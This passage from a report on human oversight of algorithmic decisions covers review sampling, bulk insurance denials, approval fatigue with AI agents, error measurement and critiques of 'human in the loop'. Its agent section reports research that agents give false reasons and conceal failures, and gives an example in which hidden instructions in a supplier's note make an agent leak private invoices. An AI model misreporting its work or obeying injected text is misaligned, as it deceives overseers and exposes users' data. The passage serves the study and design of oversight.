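Reviewing the cases with the most uncertain outputs finds the most errors in this example, but it misses the same kinds of error every day. If the tool gives wrong answers with high confidence for people who register a second address after a divorce, no officer will ever see their cases. A random sample finds few errors, but it is the only one of the three methods that can show how common errors are overall. Reviewing the cases with the highest stakes makes sense when a few mistakes would do most of the harm, provided someone has thought about who would be harmed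 most.

The office could combine all three by choosing 40 cases each day by stakes, 20 by uncertainty and 10 at random from the rest. In 20 working days, the reviewer would see 200 random cases. If she found 10 wrong recommendations among them, the error rate in the unchecked cases would probably be between 2% and 9%. That means roughly 10 to 39 wrong suspensions a day among the 430 cases that nobody checks, and more if she overlooked some errors. Managers could use this estimate to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

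The EDPS also recommends that samples represent different groups, so that errors affecting one group don't go unnoticed, and that the results lead to changes in the system and the training. It warns that reviewers often see a sample only after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no protection. All three rules in the table select from cases the tool has flagged, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged cases to find fraud or illness that the tool missed.

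How the office treats the 430 unchecked cases may matter more than how it chooses the 70 it checks. If it suspends payments in those cases anyway, it is making automated decisions and must meet the legal rules for them. It could instead continue every payment until an officer has checked the case, or raise the score at which the tool recommends suspension until it makes only 70 recommendations a day. Some fraud would then continue for longer, but nobody would lose their income because of an unchecked score.

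### Cigna's bulk denials

In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims in bulk without opening patients' files. A program called PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was on Cigna's list of those it would pay for with that diagnosis. If it wasn't, the program passed the claim to a company doctor to reject. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could submit 50 denials in ten seconds.

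Reviewing 300,000 claims at six minutes each would take about 100 doctors two months of full-time work. The reporters also found that one doctor had denied about 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had reviewed claims for seven hours every working day, she would have had less than nine seconds for each. This estimate doesn't depend on the disputed 1.2 seconds, and it supports the claim that nobody was reading the files, though it doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

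Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. The review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, although a patient could still be left with the bill. The dispute is over whether the doctors' sign-off was the medical review that insurance plans and state laws require. Cigna does not dispute that the program exists or that it matches codes. Patients sued in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without establishing that the allegations were true.

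Patients could appeal, but appeals are a weak substitute for review. The documents showed that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal denials of one type of test.

### The reported use of Lavender

The evidence about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, is weaker because it comes mainly from anonymous sources. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military had used Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The military had allegedly checked several hundred cases by hand earlier and found that the system was wrong about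 10% of the time.

The military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. Both sides agree that the system held information about suspected militants and that people were supposed to check its output. They disagree about whether it picked out targets and how carefully officers checked them. No published record or independent inquiry has settled either question.

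If the sources' account is correct, lack of time was only part of the problem. Checking that a target was a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but it would not distinguish a civilian man from a fighter. Ten minutes for the same check would not have helped, because officers also needed information about what the person did. At the alleged error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

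Logs of which records each reviewer opened, and for how long, could resolve many of the disputed questions in both cases. An organisation that expects to defend its review later should keep these logs from the start.

### Approving what an AI agent does

An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on an LLM, that carries out a task in many steps by using other software. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, while an office agent might read emails and send documents. Many agents ask a person for permission before certain steps. Like the operator at the coolant valve, that person decides whether the step goes ahead, but she may face hundreds of requests a day.

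*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an Anthropic post about its coding agent, reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure proves little by itself. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was replaced with an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

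Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects. The lower stakes can't explain the decline during the session, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment tested only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automatic check blocks harmless ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

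Users were much more critical when the agent presented a whole plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Many may have wanted a different approach, but they were at least reading what they approved. Users may therefore review a few plans more carefully than many single commands.

Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the agent was about to do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

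Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who were not software professionals supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of unwanted actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) than among people who approved every action individually. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in their group. Choosing "never" for a few dangerous actions would have prevented this, but people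 rarely did.

### When the agent makes its own case

A reviewer also has to know what she is approving, and her main source may be the agent's own description. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions and write reports that conceal failures. Even an accurate description of one step may leave out what makes it harmful. Suppose a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, but the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

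In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers saw one version and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The fourth version showed a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" next to the user's original instructions. The statement came from a separate program that recorded what the agent did, not from the agent's own account.

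| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

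Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence could be due to chance, and reviewers with the best version still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. At their pace, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 for reviewers who saw only a short description. In a separate test, the recording program detected 89% of violations. When it misses one, the reviewer gets no useful warning, so the summary adds another tool whose errors someone has to catch.

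Experienced users rely on other shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' company. Some treated code as correct if it passed its tests, although incorrect code can pass too. But the developers also prevented problems by restricting the agent before it started and working out the plan with it. These measures take less time than reading every command, and they work even when the reviewer is tired.

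### Fewer decisions, and more attention for each

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the attention and skills that supervision requires. They propose a combination of measures, several of which reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Developers would define what an agent may do without asking, and have software check anything that doesn't need human judgment. A person could also review all of an agent's changes together after it finishes a unit of work. This suits a draft or code that nobody has used yet, but it comes too late for emails the agent has already sent.

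For the remaining decisions, Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to think more. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, choose between several options instead of accepting or rejecting one, and answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind. The evidence for recording a view first is mixed, as the heart-sound trial showed.

Employers would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, and divide long sessions into shifts. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying work without AI and learn to recognise when their attention fades. They would need enough expertise to judge the output, gain nothing from approving it, and have no productivity targets that discourage careful checking. These proposals closely match the four conditions, and most would also suit the welfare office.

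Mitchell and colleagues also suggest monitoring the reviewers. If reviewers spend less and less time on each request but approve just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes are high, they may no longer be paying attention. Auditors would also compare the agent's summaries with the raw logs of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may change their behaviour just to score well. An employer could reduce the first two risks by reporting results only for whole teams. The paper argues for these practices but doesn't test them together.

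*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. It recommends that organisations require approval at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under this approach, an agent might edit a draft freely but need approval to delete the only copy. Organisations could then relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable.

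Past approvals don't prove that an agent is reliable, since they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers also train agents on these approvals, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept. Before giving an agent more freedom, an organisation should check what a sample of the agent's past actions actually did.

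## How to test the review and keep it working

Reviewers can have enough time, information and authority and still introduce more errors than they correct. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and the EDPS calls it effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To apply this standard, an organisation has to compare the errors that remain after review with those the tool would have made by itself.

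### Errors before and after review

Suppose an insurer's tool recommends paying or refusing each of 10,000 claims, and 400 of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewers correct 70% of these, or 280, which leaves 120. They also wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,600 correct recommendations, which adds 192 new errors. The total falls from 400 to 312. But if they wrongly overturned 3%, they would add 288 errors and the total would be 408, more than if the insurer had accepted every recommendation.

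The break-even point is the false override rate at which reviewers add as many errors as they correct. Here it is 280 / 9,600, or about 2.9%. It is so low because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones 24 to 1, so even a small rate of false overrides produces many errors.

A more accurate tool lowers the break-even point further. If the tool were wrong in only 100 of the 10,000 claims, reviewers with the same catch rate would correct 70 errors, and the break-even point would be 0.7%. At a false override rate of 2%, they would add 198 errors, raising the total from 100 to 228. The insurer therefore needs to repeat the calculation whenever the supplier updates the tool.

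The calculation assumes that each false override produces an error. This is true when there are only two possible answers and nobody checks the reviewer's decision. If a supervisor corrected half of the false overrides before they took effect, the break-even point would double to about 5.8%. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may choose another treatment that works just as well. She may also replace a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one, which should not count as a correction.

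The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. If most of the 280 corrections prevent small overpayments and most of the 192 new errors are refusals to pay for treatment, the review does more harm than good even though it reduces the total number of errors.

### What the override rate leaves out

The reviewers in the example overturned 472 recommendations, or 4.7% of the total. At another insurer with the same tool, reviewers could have the same override rate and much worse results:

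| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 280 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 192 of 9,600 | 312 of 9,600 |
| Total overrides | 472 | 472 |
| Errors after review | 312 | 552 |

The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. Reviewers at both insurers also follow the tool about 95% of the time. The figure alone can't show whether the officers overruled VioGén mainly when it was wrong.

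An override rate can still expose a very poor review. If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers override it in only 1%, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. A rising rate is harder to interpret, because the tool may have got worse or the reviewers may have become more suspicious of it.

### Sensitivity and response bias

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to study how people find an AI system's errors. The theory separates *sensitivity* (how well someone can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones) from *response bias* (how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive).

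In this theory, each recommendation comes with some evidence that it is wrong, such as a doctor's letter that contradicts it. Wrong recommendations usually come with more of this evidence than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. If we draw each group as a bell curve, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. The reviewer overrides the tool when the evidence exceeds her threshold. Response bias is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to that threshold.

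Both calculations start by converting the catch rate and the false override rate to z-scores. A rate's z-score is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, and most spreadsheets can calculate it with NORM.S.INV. For the first insurer, the z-score of 70% is 0.52 and the z-score of 2% is −2.05.

- Sensitivity is the first z-score minus the second: 0.52 − (−2.05), or about 2.6.
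- Response bias is minus half their sum: −0.5 × (0.52 − 2.05), or about 0.8.

A sensitivity of zero means that reviewers override correct and wrong recommendations equally often. A positive response bias means that they need fairly strong evidence before they override. At the second insurer, sensitivity is 1.6 and response bias is 1.0, so its reviewers are worse at recognising errors and more reluctant to override. If reviewers catch every error in a test, the z-score is infinite, so a common correction for both rates is to add 0.5 to the number of overrides and 1 to the number of cases before calculating.

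Training and incentives tend to affect different measures. Training reviewers on the tool's typical mistakes, or giving them a better source of information, can help them to distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones, which raises sensitivity. A bonus or a reprimand changes what they stand to gain or lose by overriding, which moves the threshold. The theory predicts these results for the first insurer:

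| Change | Sensitivity | Response bias | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.8 | 70% | 2.0% | 312 |
| A bonus for each error caught | 2.6 | 0.5 | 78% | 3.7% | 439 |
| Managers ask for stronger reasons to override | 2.6 | 1.0 | 61% | 1.1% | 260 |
| Training on the tool's typical mistakes | 3.0 | 0.8 | 77% | 1.2% | 205 |

The new values of sensitivity and bias are invented, but they show why a manager has to measure both rates. The bonus raises the catch rate slightly more than the training does, but it leaves the insurer with more errors than it would have without reviewers. Asking for stronger reasons lowers the catch rate but still reduces total errors, although it would increase total harm if the tool's errors were much more harmful than the reviewers' own.

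The distinction is less clear in practice. Training that shows only failures may make reviewers suspicious of everything, and an incentive may improve sensitivity if it gets them to look more carefully. But according to research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer.

An experiment with airport security officers shows how an instruction can move the threshold. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 officers to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten hardly changed their behaviour. The other 21 found more of the prohibited items they knew from training (90% instead of 79%), but also raised false alarms on 25% of harmless bags instead of 9%. Eye tracking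 showed no clear change in how often they looked at the relevant part of the image, which suggests they were deciding differently rather than searching better.

The standard formula misleadingly indicated that these officers had become less sensitive, because it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating *d<sub>a</sub>*, which allows for different widths. If *s* is the ratio of the widths, *d<sub>a</sub>* is √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × (z-score of the catch rate − *s* × z-score of the false override rate). They suggest setting *s* to 0.5 for this kind of task, which gives a *d<sub>a</sub>* of about 2.0 for the first insurer. The right value of *s* for claims reviewers is unknown. If the two measures move in opposite directions after a training course, the insurer should not conclude that the course changed sensitivity.

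A tool can also move the threshold without anyone intending it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than those who worked alone. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect where they set the threshold. The experiment measured how well people recognised themes, not how well they caught the AI's errors, but a tool could still change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy.

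### False threats in airport X-rays

Ordinary case records rarely show how many errors reviewers have missed. Airports have dealt with this problem for years, because almost no passenger carries a bomb. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screening officer then learns whether she responded correctly.

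Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the method makes threats less rare, gives officers feedback they would almost never get without it, and lets employers calculate how many inserted threats each officer finds. Many countries require the method. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before screening bags again. The EDPS recommends similar technology for people who oversee automated decisions.

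The method works only if the images look real. Fifty-one officers at a European airport rated 600 of them and judged about a third unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. The officers found fault with 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those that showed it inside a bag.

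Officers at that airport found 88% of the inserted threats on average. They probably find a smaller share of real ones, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Detection rates for inserted threats are more useful for comparing officers, because those who find more of them also do better in certification tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues consider the method useful despite its faults, but their study examined only how realistic the images looked. Real threats are too rare to show directly whether the method helps officers find them.

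Testing also achieves little if nobody uses the results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that airports had failed to send their projection results to a national database, which limited the use of those results in training. The airports' regulator has since acted on this. According to GAO, the regulator had also found that the pass rates were unreliable in one of its covert testing programmes, in which role players tested officers at airports.

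### Planting errors in a review

An insurer can plant errors in a similar way. The best ones are copies of mistakes the tool has made, which the insurer can collect from appeals, complaints and random audits. The insurer can also make the tool produce new ones, for example by entering the wrong date of treatment in a copy of a file and recording the recommendation. Errors that someone writes by hand are more likely to look odd. The set should include errors that the tool made with high confidence and cases that it failed to flag. The set will probably still be too easy, because it can't include copies of mistakes that haven't been noticed.

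Langer and colleagues point out that testers must also choose a standard of fairness before they plant an unfair recommendation. The choice can determine whether a reviewer passes the test, because one standard might require the same answer for two claimants whose files differ only in nationality, while another might compare refusal rates between whole groups.

The test must not harm the people whose cases it uses. The safest approach is to copy closed claims, change the names and other identifying details, and make sure the copies can't trigger a payment or a refusal. Some airports test officers with previously recorded images of bags, which staff can check for realism in advance. These images work only where officers can't see the real bag. Similarly, a copied claim works for a reviewer who only reads the file, but if the reviewer phones the patient, a colleague has to answer as the patient.

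If the insurer uses live claims instead, the software must hold back the reviewer's decision, tell her at once that the recommendation was planted, and return the claim for a normal review. The insurer should never plant errors in urgent claims, because even a short delay could do harm. Reviewers should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when.

A test needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate with useful precision. If reviewers catch 42 of 60, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 80%. For the tool with 400 errors, the break-even false override rate would then be between 2.4% and 3.3%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 planted errors. Reviewing the 60 cases takes only six hours in total if each takes six minutes, but eight reviewers would get seven or eight cases each, which is too few to rank individuals.

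The false override rate needs a larger sample because it is low and a small difference matters. If reviewers wrongly overturned 12 of 600 correct recommendations, the rate would be 2%, but the interval would be about 1.2% to 3.5%, which includes the break-even point. With 48 of 2,400, the interval would be about 1.5% to 2.6%. The insurer doesn't need planted cases to measure this rate. At 500 claims a day, the tool makes about 2,400 correct recommendations a week, and reviewers override it about 118 times. Experts can judge those 118 cases again, mixed with some approved ones, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The result is only as reliable as the experts' judgment, so two of them should judge any doubtful case.

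Planting errors also makes them more common. As Sterchi and colleagues explain, people report a target more readily when many cases contain one, so both hits and false alarms increase. If half the recommendations in a test are wrong, the catch rate will probably look better than it is in everyday work. Adding 60 errors to a month's 10,000 claims mostly avoids this problem when the tool already makes 400, because the share of wrong recommendations rises only from 4% to 4.6%. But if the tool makes only ten errors a month, 60 planted ones make errors seven times as common. The measured catch rate then applies to reviewers who regularly encounter planted errors, and it may fall if the insurer stops planting them.

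An insurer can use the same tests to improve the review. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest comparing different designs, checking whether reviewers follow procedures, and measuring how well the arrangement performs over the long term. For example, half of the insurer's reviewers could spend a month reading the file before seeing the recommendation, while the other half read it afterwards. Reviewers should also decide some randomly chosen claims without the tool, because otherwise the insurer won't know whether it still helps them.

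### What to log

Catch rates show how often reviewers miss errors, but someone who wants to know why a particular decision went wrong has to reconstruct it. For this, the organisation needs a record of:

1. the version of the tool and its settings, such as the score above which it recommends refusal;
2. a copy of the data the tool received, because the original file may change;
3. what the reviewer saw on the screen, including any score, explanation or warning, and when it appeared;
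4. who reviewed the case, and any judgment she recorded before she saw the recommendation;
5. which documents she opened and for how long, and any other checks, such as phone calls;
6. her decision and a short reason for it, for approvals as well as overrides;
7. what happened next, including payments, appeals and later corrections;
8. whether the case was planted, in a field that reviewers can't see.

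A good way to test the log is to pick ten old decisions and ask someone who was not involved to explain each one from the record alone. If she can't tell whether the reviewer saw a warning, the log is incomplete. Even a complete log has limits, since a reviewer may open a document without reading it or paste the same reason into every case.

Some of these records may be on the supplier's servers. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises organisations that use AI agents to require access to incident records, independent review, and clear procedures for reporting failures. An insurer should write this access into the contract before it buys any tool. It should also keep the logs for as long as a patient can appeal, which may be longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months.

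### When to retrain, hire or withdraw

An organisation should decide in advance which results will make it act, because once they arrive, managers can usually find a reason to wait. The first insurer might choose these triggers:

| Trigger | Response | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch fewer than 36 of 60 planted errors | Retrain the reviewers | The planted errors may have been harder than usual, or the reviewers may lack time rather than skill |
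| The typical time per case falls below what a proper check takes | Add staff or reduce the number of cases | The cases may have become easier, or the reviewers may be faster with practice; some may also leave files open to seem thorough |
| A random audit finds that the tool's error rate has doubled to 8% | Suspend the tool until someone finds the cause | The auditors may have become stricter, and a normal average can hide a failure that affects a small group |
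| Reviewers make fewer errors without the tool than with it | Withdraw the tool | They may have had easier cases or more time when they worked without it |

Chance can also set off a trigger. If the true catch rate is 70%, reviewers will still catch fewer than 36 of 60 errors in about one of every 27 tests. With monthly tests, this would happen about once every two years. Waiting for a second bad month would prevent most false alarms but would let a real decline continue for another month.

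Before paying for training, the insurer should check which measure has changed. If the catch rate has fallen but sensitivity has not, reviewers can probably still recognise errors but have become more reluctant to override. The cause may be a new target, or a manager who criticised someone for an override. If sensitivity has fallen, training may help, but so might restoring a document that reviewers no longer receive.

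If the tool's error rate doubled, the insurer would have 424 errors after review instead of 312, even if the reviewers performed as well as before. But suspending the tool is not always safe, because staff may be out of practice. Exercises with the tool switched off can show how well they would cope. A partial suspension may be enough. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead stops using a diagnostic tool for the affected conditions only, then tells the hospital's digital team and the supplier. An error that could have killed someone should lead to an immediate investigation, whatever the averages are.

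The people who run the tests should be independent of the manager whose budget is at stake, as should the person who reclassifies the tool after a change. The EDPS calls for regular external audits of both the reviewers' work and the software. It also presents researcher Johann Laux's proposal to rotate auditors, so that they don't grow too close to the organisation, and to publish the results of human oversight tests.

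## When human review is the wrong safeguard

When a test shows that reviewers miss most of a tool's errors, or add more errors than they remove, training them better sometimes works. But some decisions are badly suited to human review, and another arrangement would protect people more. An organisation that uses a tool for decisions about people can have someone review every case, have someone review only the exceptions, let the tool decide and hear appeals afterwards, or do without the tool.

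### The best case for each arrangement

Reviewing every case is worth the effort when reviewers have information that the tool lacks and enough time to use it. The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could discount some wrong scores because they had the caller's account. Full review also means, at least in principle, that a person considers each case before anyone suffers the consequences.

Reviewing only the exceptions lets an office spend more time on difficult cases. Suppose officers handle 1,000 benefit applications a week at six minutes each, and 800 of these plainly meet the published conditions. If software approves those 800 by itself, the same officers have 30 minutes for each of the other 200. The office can let the software grant benefits but require a person to make any refusal. Wrong approvals then cost public money, which a random audit can estimate, but nobody loses the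 money they need for rent because software refused them without human review.

Full automation with appeal suits decisions that follow from a clear rule and undisputed facts. A tax authority that charges a fixed penalty for late returns only has to compare two dates. An officer who confirmed each penalty would add delay and occasional mistakes, and might excuse some people and not others for no good reason. The authority can also test the whole procedure before applying it to anyone. The weak point is that people may not appeal, because they don't know they can or lack the time and money, and Cigna, for example, expected few appeals.

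When a tool's method is unsound, the right safeguard is not to use it, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 between July and December and nothing from January to June would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had correctly claimed benefits. An officer who checked the arithmetic would have found it correct. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

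### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks governments rely on human review far too readily. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

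He finds two flaws in these policies. First, they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Second, they make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend a tool on its merits can justify adopting it by saying that a person makes the final decision. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who made the decision.

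*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the second flaw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence imposed by a judge who had looked at a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The developer kept the method secret, so the defendant could not check how the program had calculated his score. The court allowed judges to use such scores if they did not determine the sentence and came with a written warning about their limitations. It did not ask for evidence that judges who read the warning would give the scores the right weight.

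Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would also need empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. A welfare office would therefore have to plant errors and measure how many its reviewers caught before it stopped anyone's payments, and a city council might vote on the results.

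Green also considers appeals after the event a weak substitute for such a justification. The staff who hear them can face the same pressures as other reviewers. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises his comments to the Financial Times about Gmail, in which he noted that human overseers have many cases to review and little time.

His proposal has drawbacks. A small agency may be unable to run a proper test, though several could share one. Elected bodies can also approve bad tools, especially when the people who would suffer are few or unpopular. An elected government ran Robodebt. The strongest objection is that the proposal requires evidence about the new tool but not about the officials who make the decisions now, and they may do worse than the tool. An agency can meet that objection by testing both on the same cases.

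The first flaw also depends on working conditions, since many experiments gave reviewers fewer sources of information than they would have at work. The evidence is therefore stronger against policies that merely require a reviewer than against human review in general. But this supports Green's main demand, because an agency can find out whether its own review works only by testing it.

### "Humanwashing"

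Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that many people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to "greenwashing", in which companies advertise a product's environmental benefits and keep quiet about the damage.

The phrase "in the loop" has been traced to engineering. In a remotely operated machine, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and a person can be part of this circuit. A loan decision has no such circuit, because the outcome does not normally return to the sources that supplied the information. In everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means only keeping them informed. A supplier can therefore use the phrase to suggest that a person controls the decision when that person only receives a copy of the result.

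An organisation can benefit legally from a vague claim that a person took part in a decision, because the people affected may lose the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR unless they find out that the review was a token one.

Wilson and colleagues did not measure how common misleading claims are. They also suspect humanwashing wherever a reviewer has no evident effect, although the reviewer may have an unmeasured one. And the phrase can be precise, as in Baum and Laux's test of whether the process could produce a decision without the person. Still, their advice is useful to buyers, who should ask whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions, what difference that person is supposed to make, and what evidence there is of it. A supplier who advertises human review should be able to tell them what share of errors its reviewers catch.

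### A decision-maker who can hear reasons

Some people would object to an automated decision even if it were correct. A woman whose payment is about to stop may want to explain that a large deposit was a loan from her sister, or that she still receives post at her former husband's address because she left in a hurry. Software can use such facts only if its designers anticipated them. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that justice to individuals requires someone to assess each case on its own merits, whereas a statistical model treats a person like earlier people with similar data. On this view, the woman is owed a human decision even if people make no fewer mistakes than the software.

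She also has an interest in someone answering for the result. If an official refuses her benefit, she can ask for reasons and challenge them, and a court can overrule the official. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the tool. Ji considers it just as important that the person subject to the decision can understand, question and influence it.

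In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined arguments for a general right to have a human decide and found that none justifies it. People may give reasons that had nothing to do with how they decided, and a tired official can ignore a claimant as completely as a program can. Huq thinks people would usually gain more from a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, one based on predictions that match what actually happens.

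Part of this disagreement is about how much accuracy to give up for a hearing. Suppose a tool would wrongly stop 40 payments in every 1,000, and officers who listened to every claimant would wrongly stop 50. Ten more people would lose money unfairly so that all 1,000 could have a hearing. Some people would accept extra errors like these in prison sentencing, where the state condemns a person as well as predicting what they will do, but few would accept them in cancer testing, because nothing a patient says at a hearing changes whether she has a tumour.

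The argument also supports less review than its defenders sometimes suppose. An officer who only reads files may catch errors, but she does not hear claimants' reasons. A short conversation before any refusal would do more for claimants' dignity than a check of every file, and successful applicants rarely need such a conversation. The rights to human intervention in European and British law partly reflect this concern, although claimants may be able to use them only after the decision.

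### The case for less review

If a tool is more accurate than the reviewer and she can't tell when it is wrong, her overrides will add errors on average. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, which suggests that this is common. It is little comfort to the people harmed by these added errors that a human made them. Review also takes time, and the delay can harm a family waiting for money. For some physical dangers, such as an imminent car crash, waiting for a person to act leads to deaths.

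A reviewer's value may also decline over the years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, argues that people need practice to keep the skill of overseeing a system, and that a good system takes that practice away. It recommends regular work without the tool. If an organisation won't pay for that, its reviewers may end up approving outputs they can no longer properly check.

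The best evidence for reducing review comes from breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested whether software could decide which images needed two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading.

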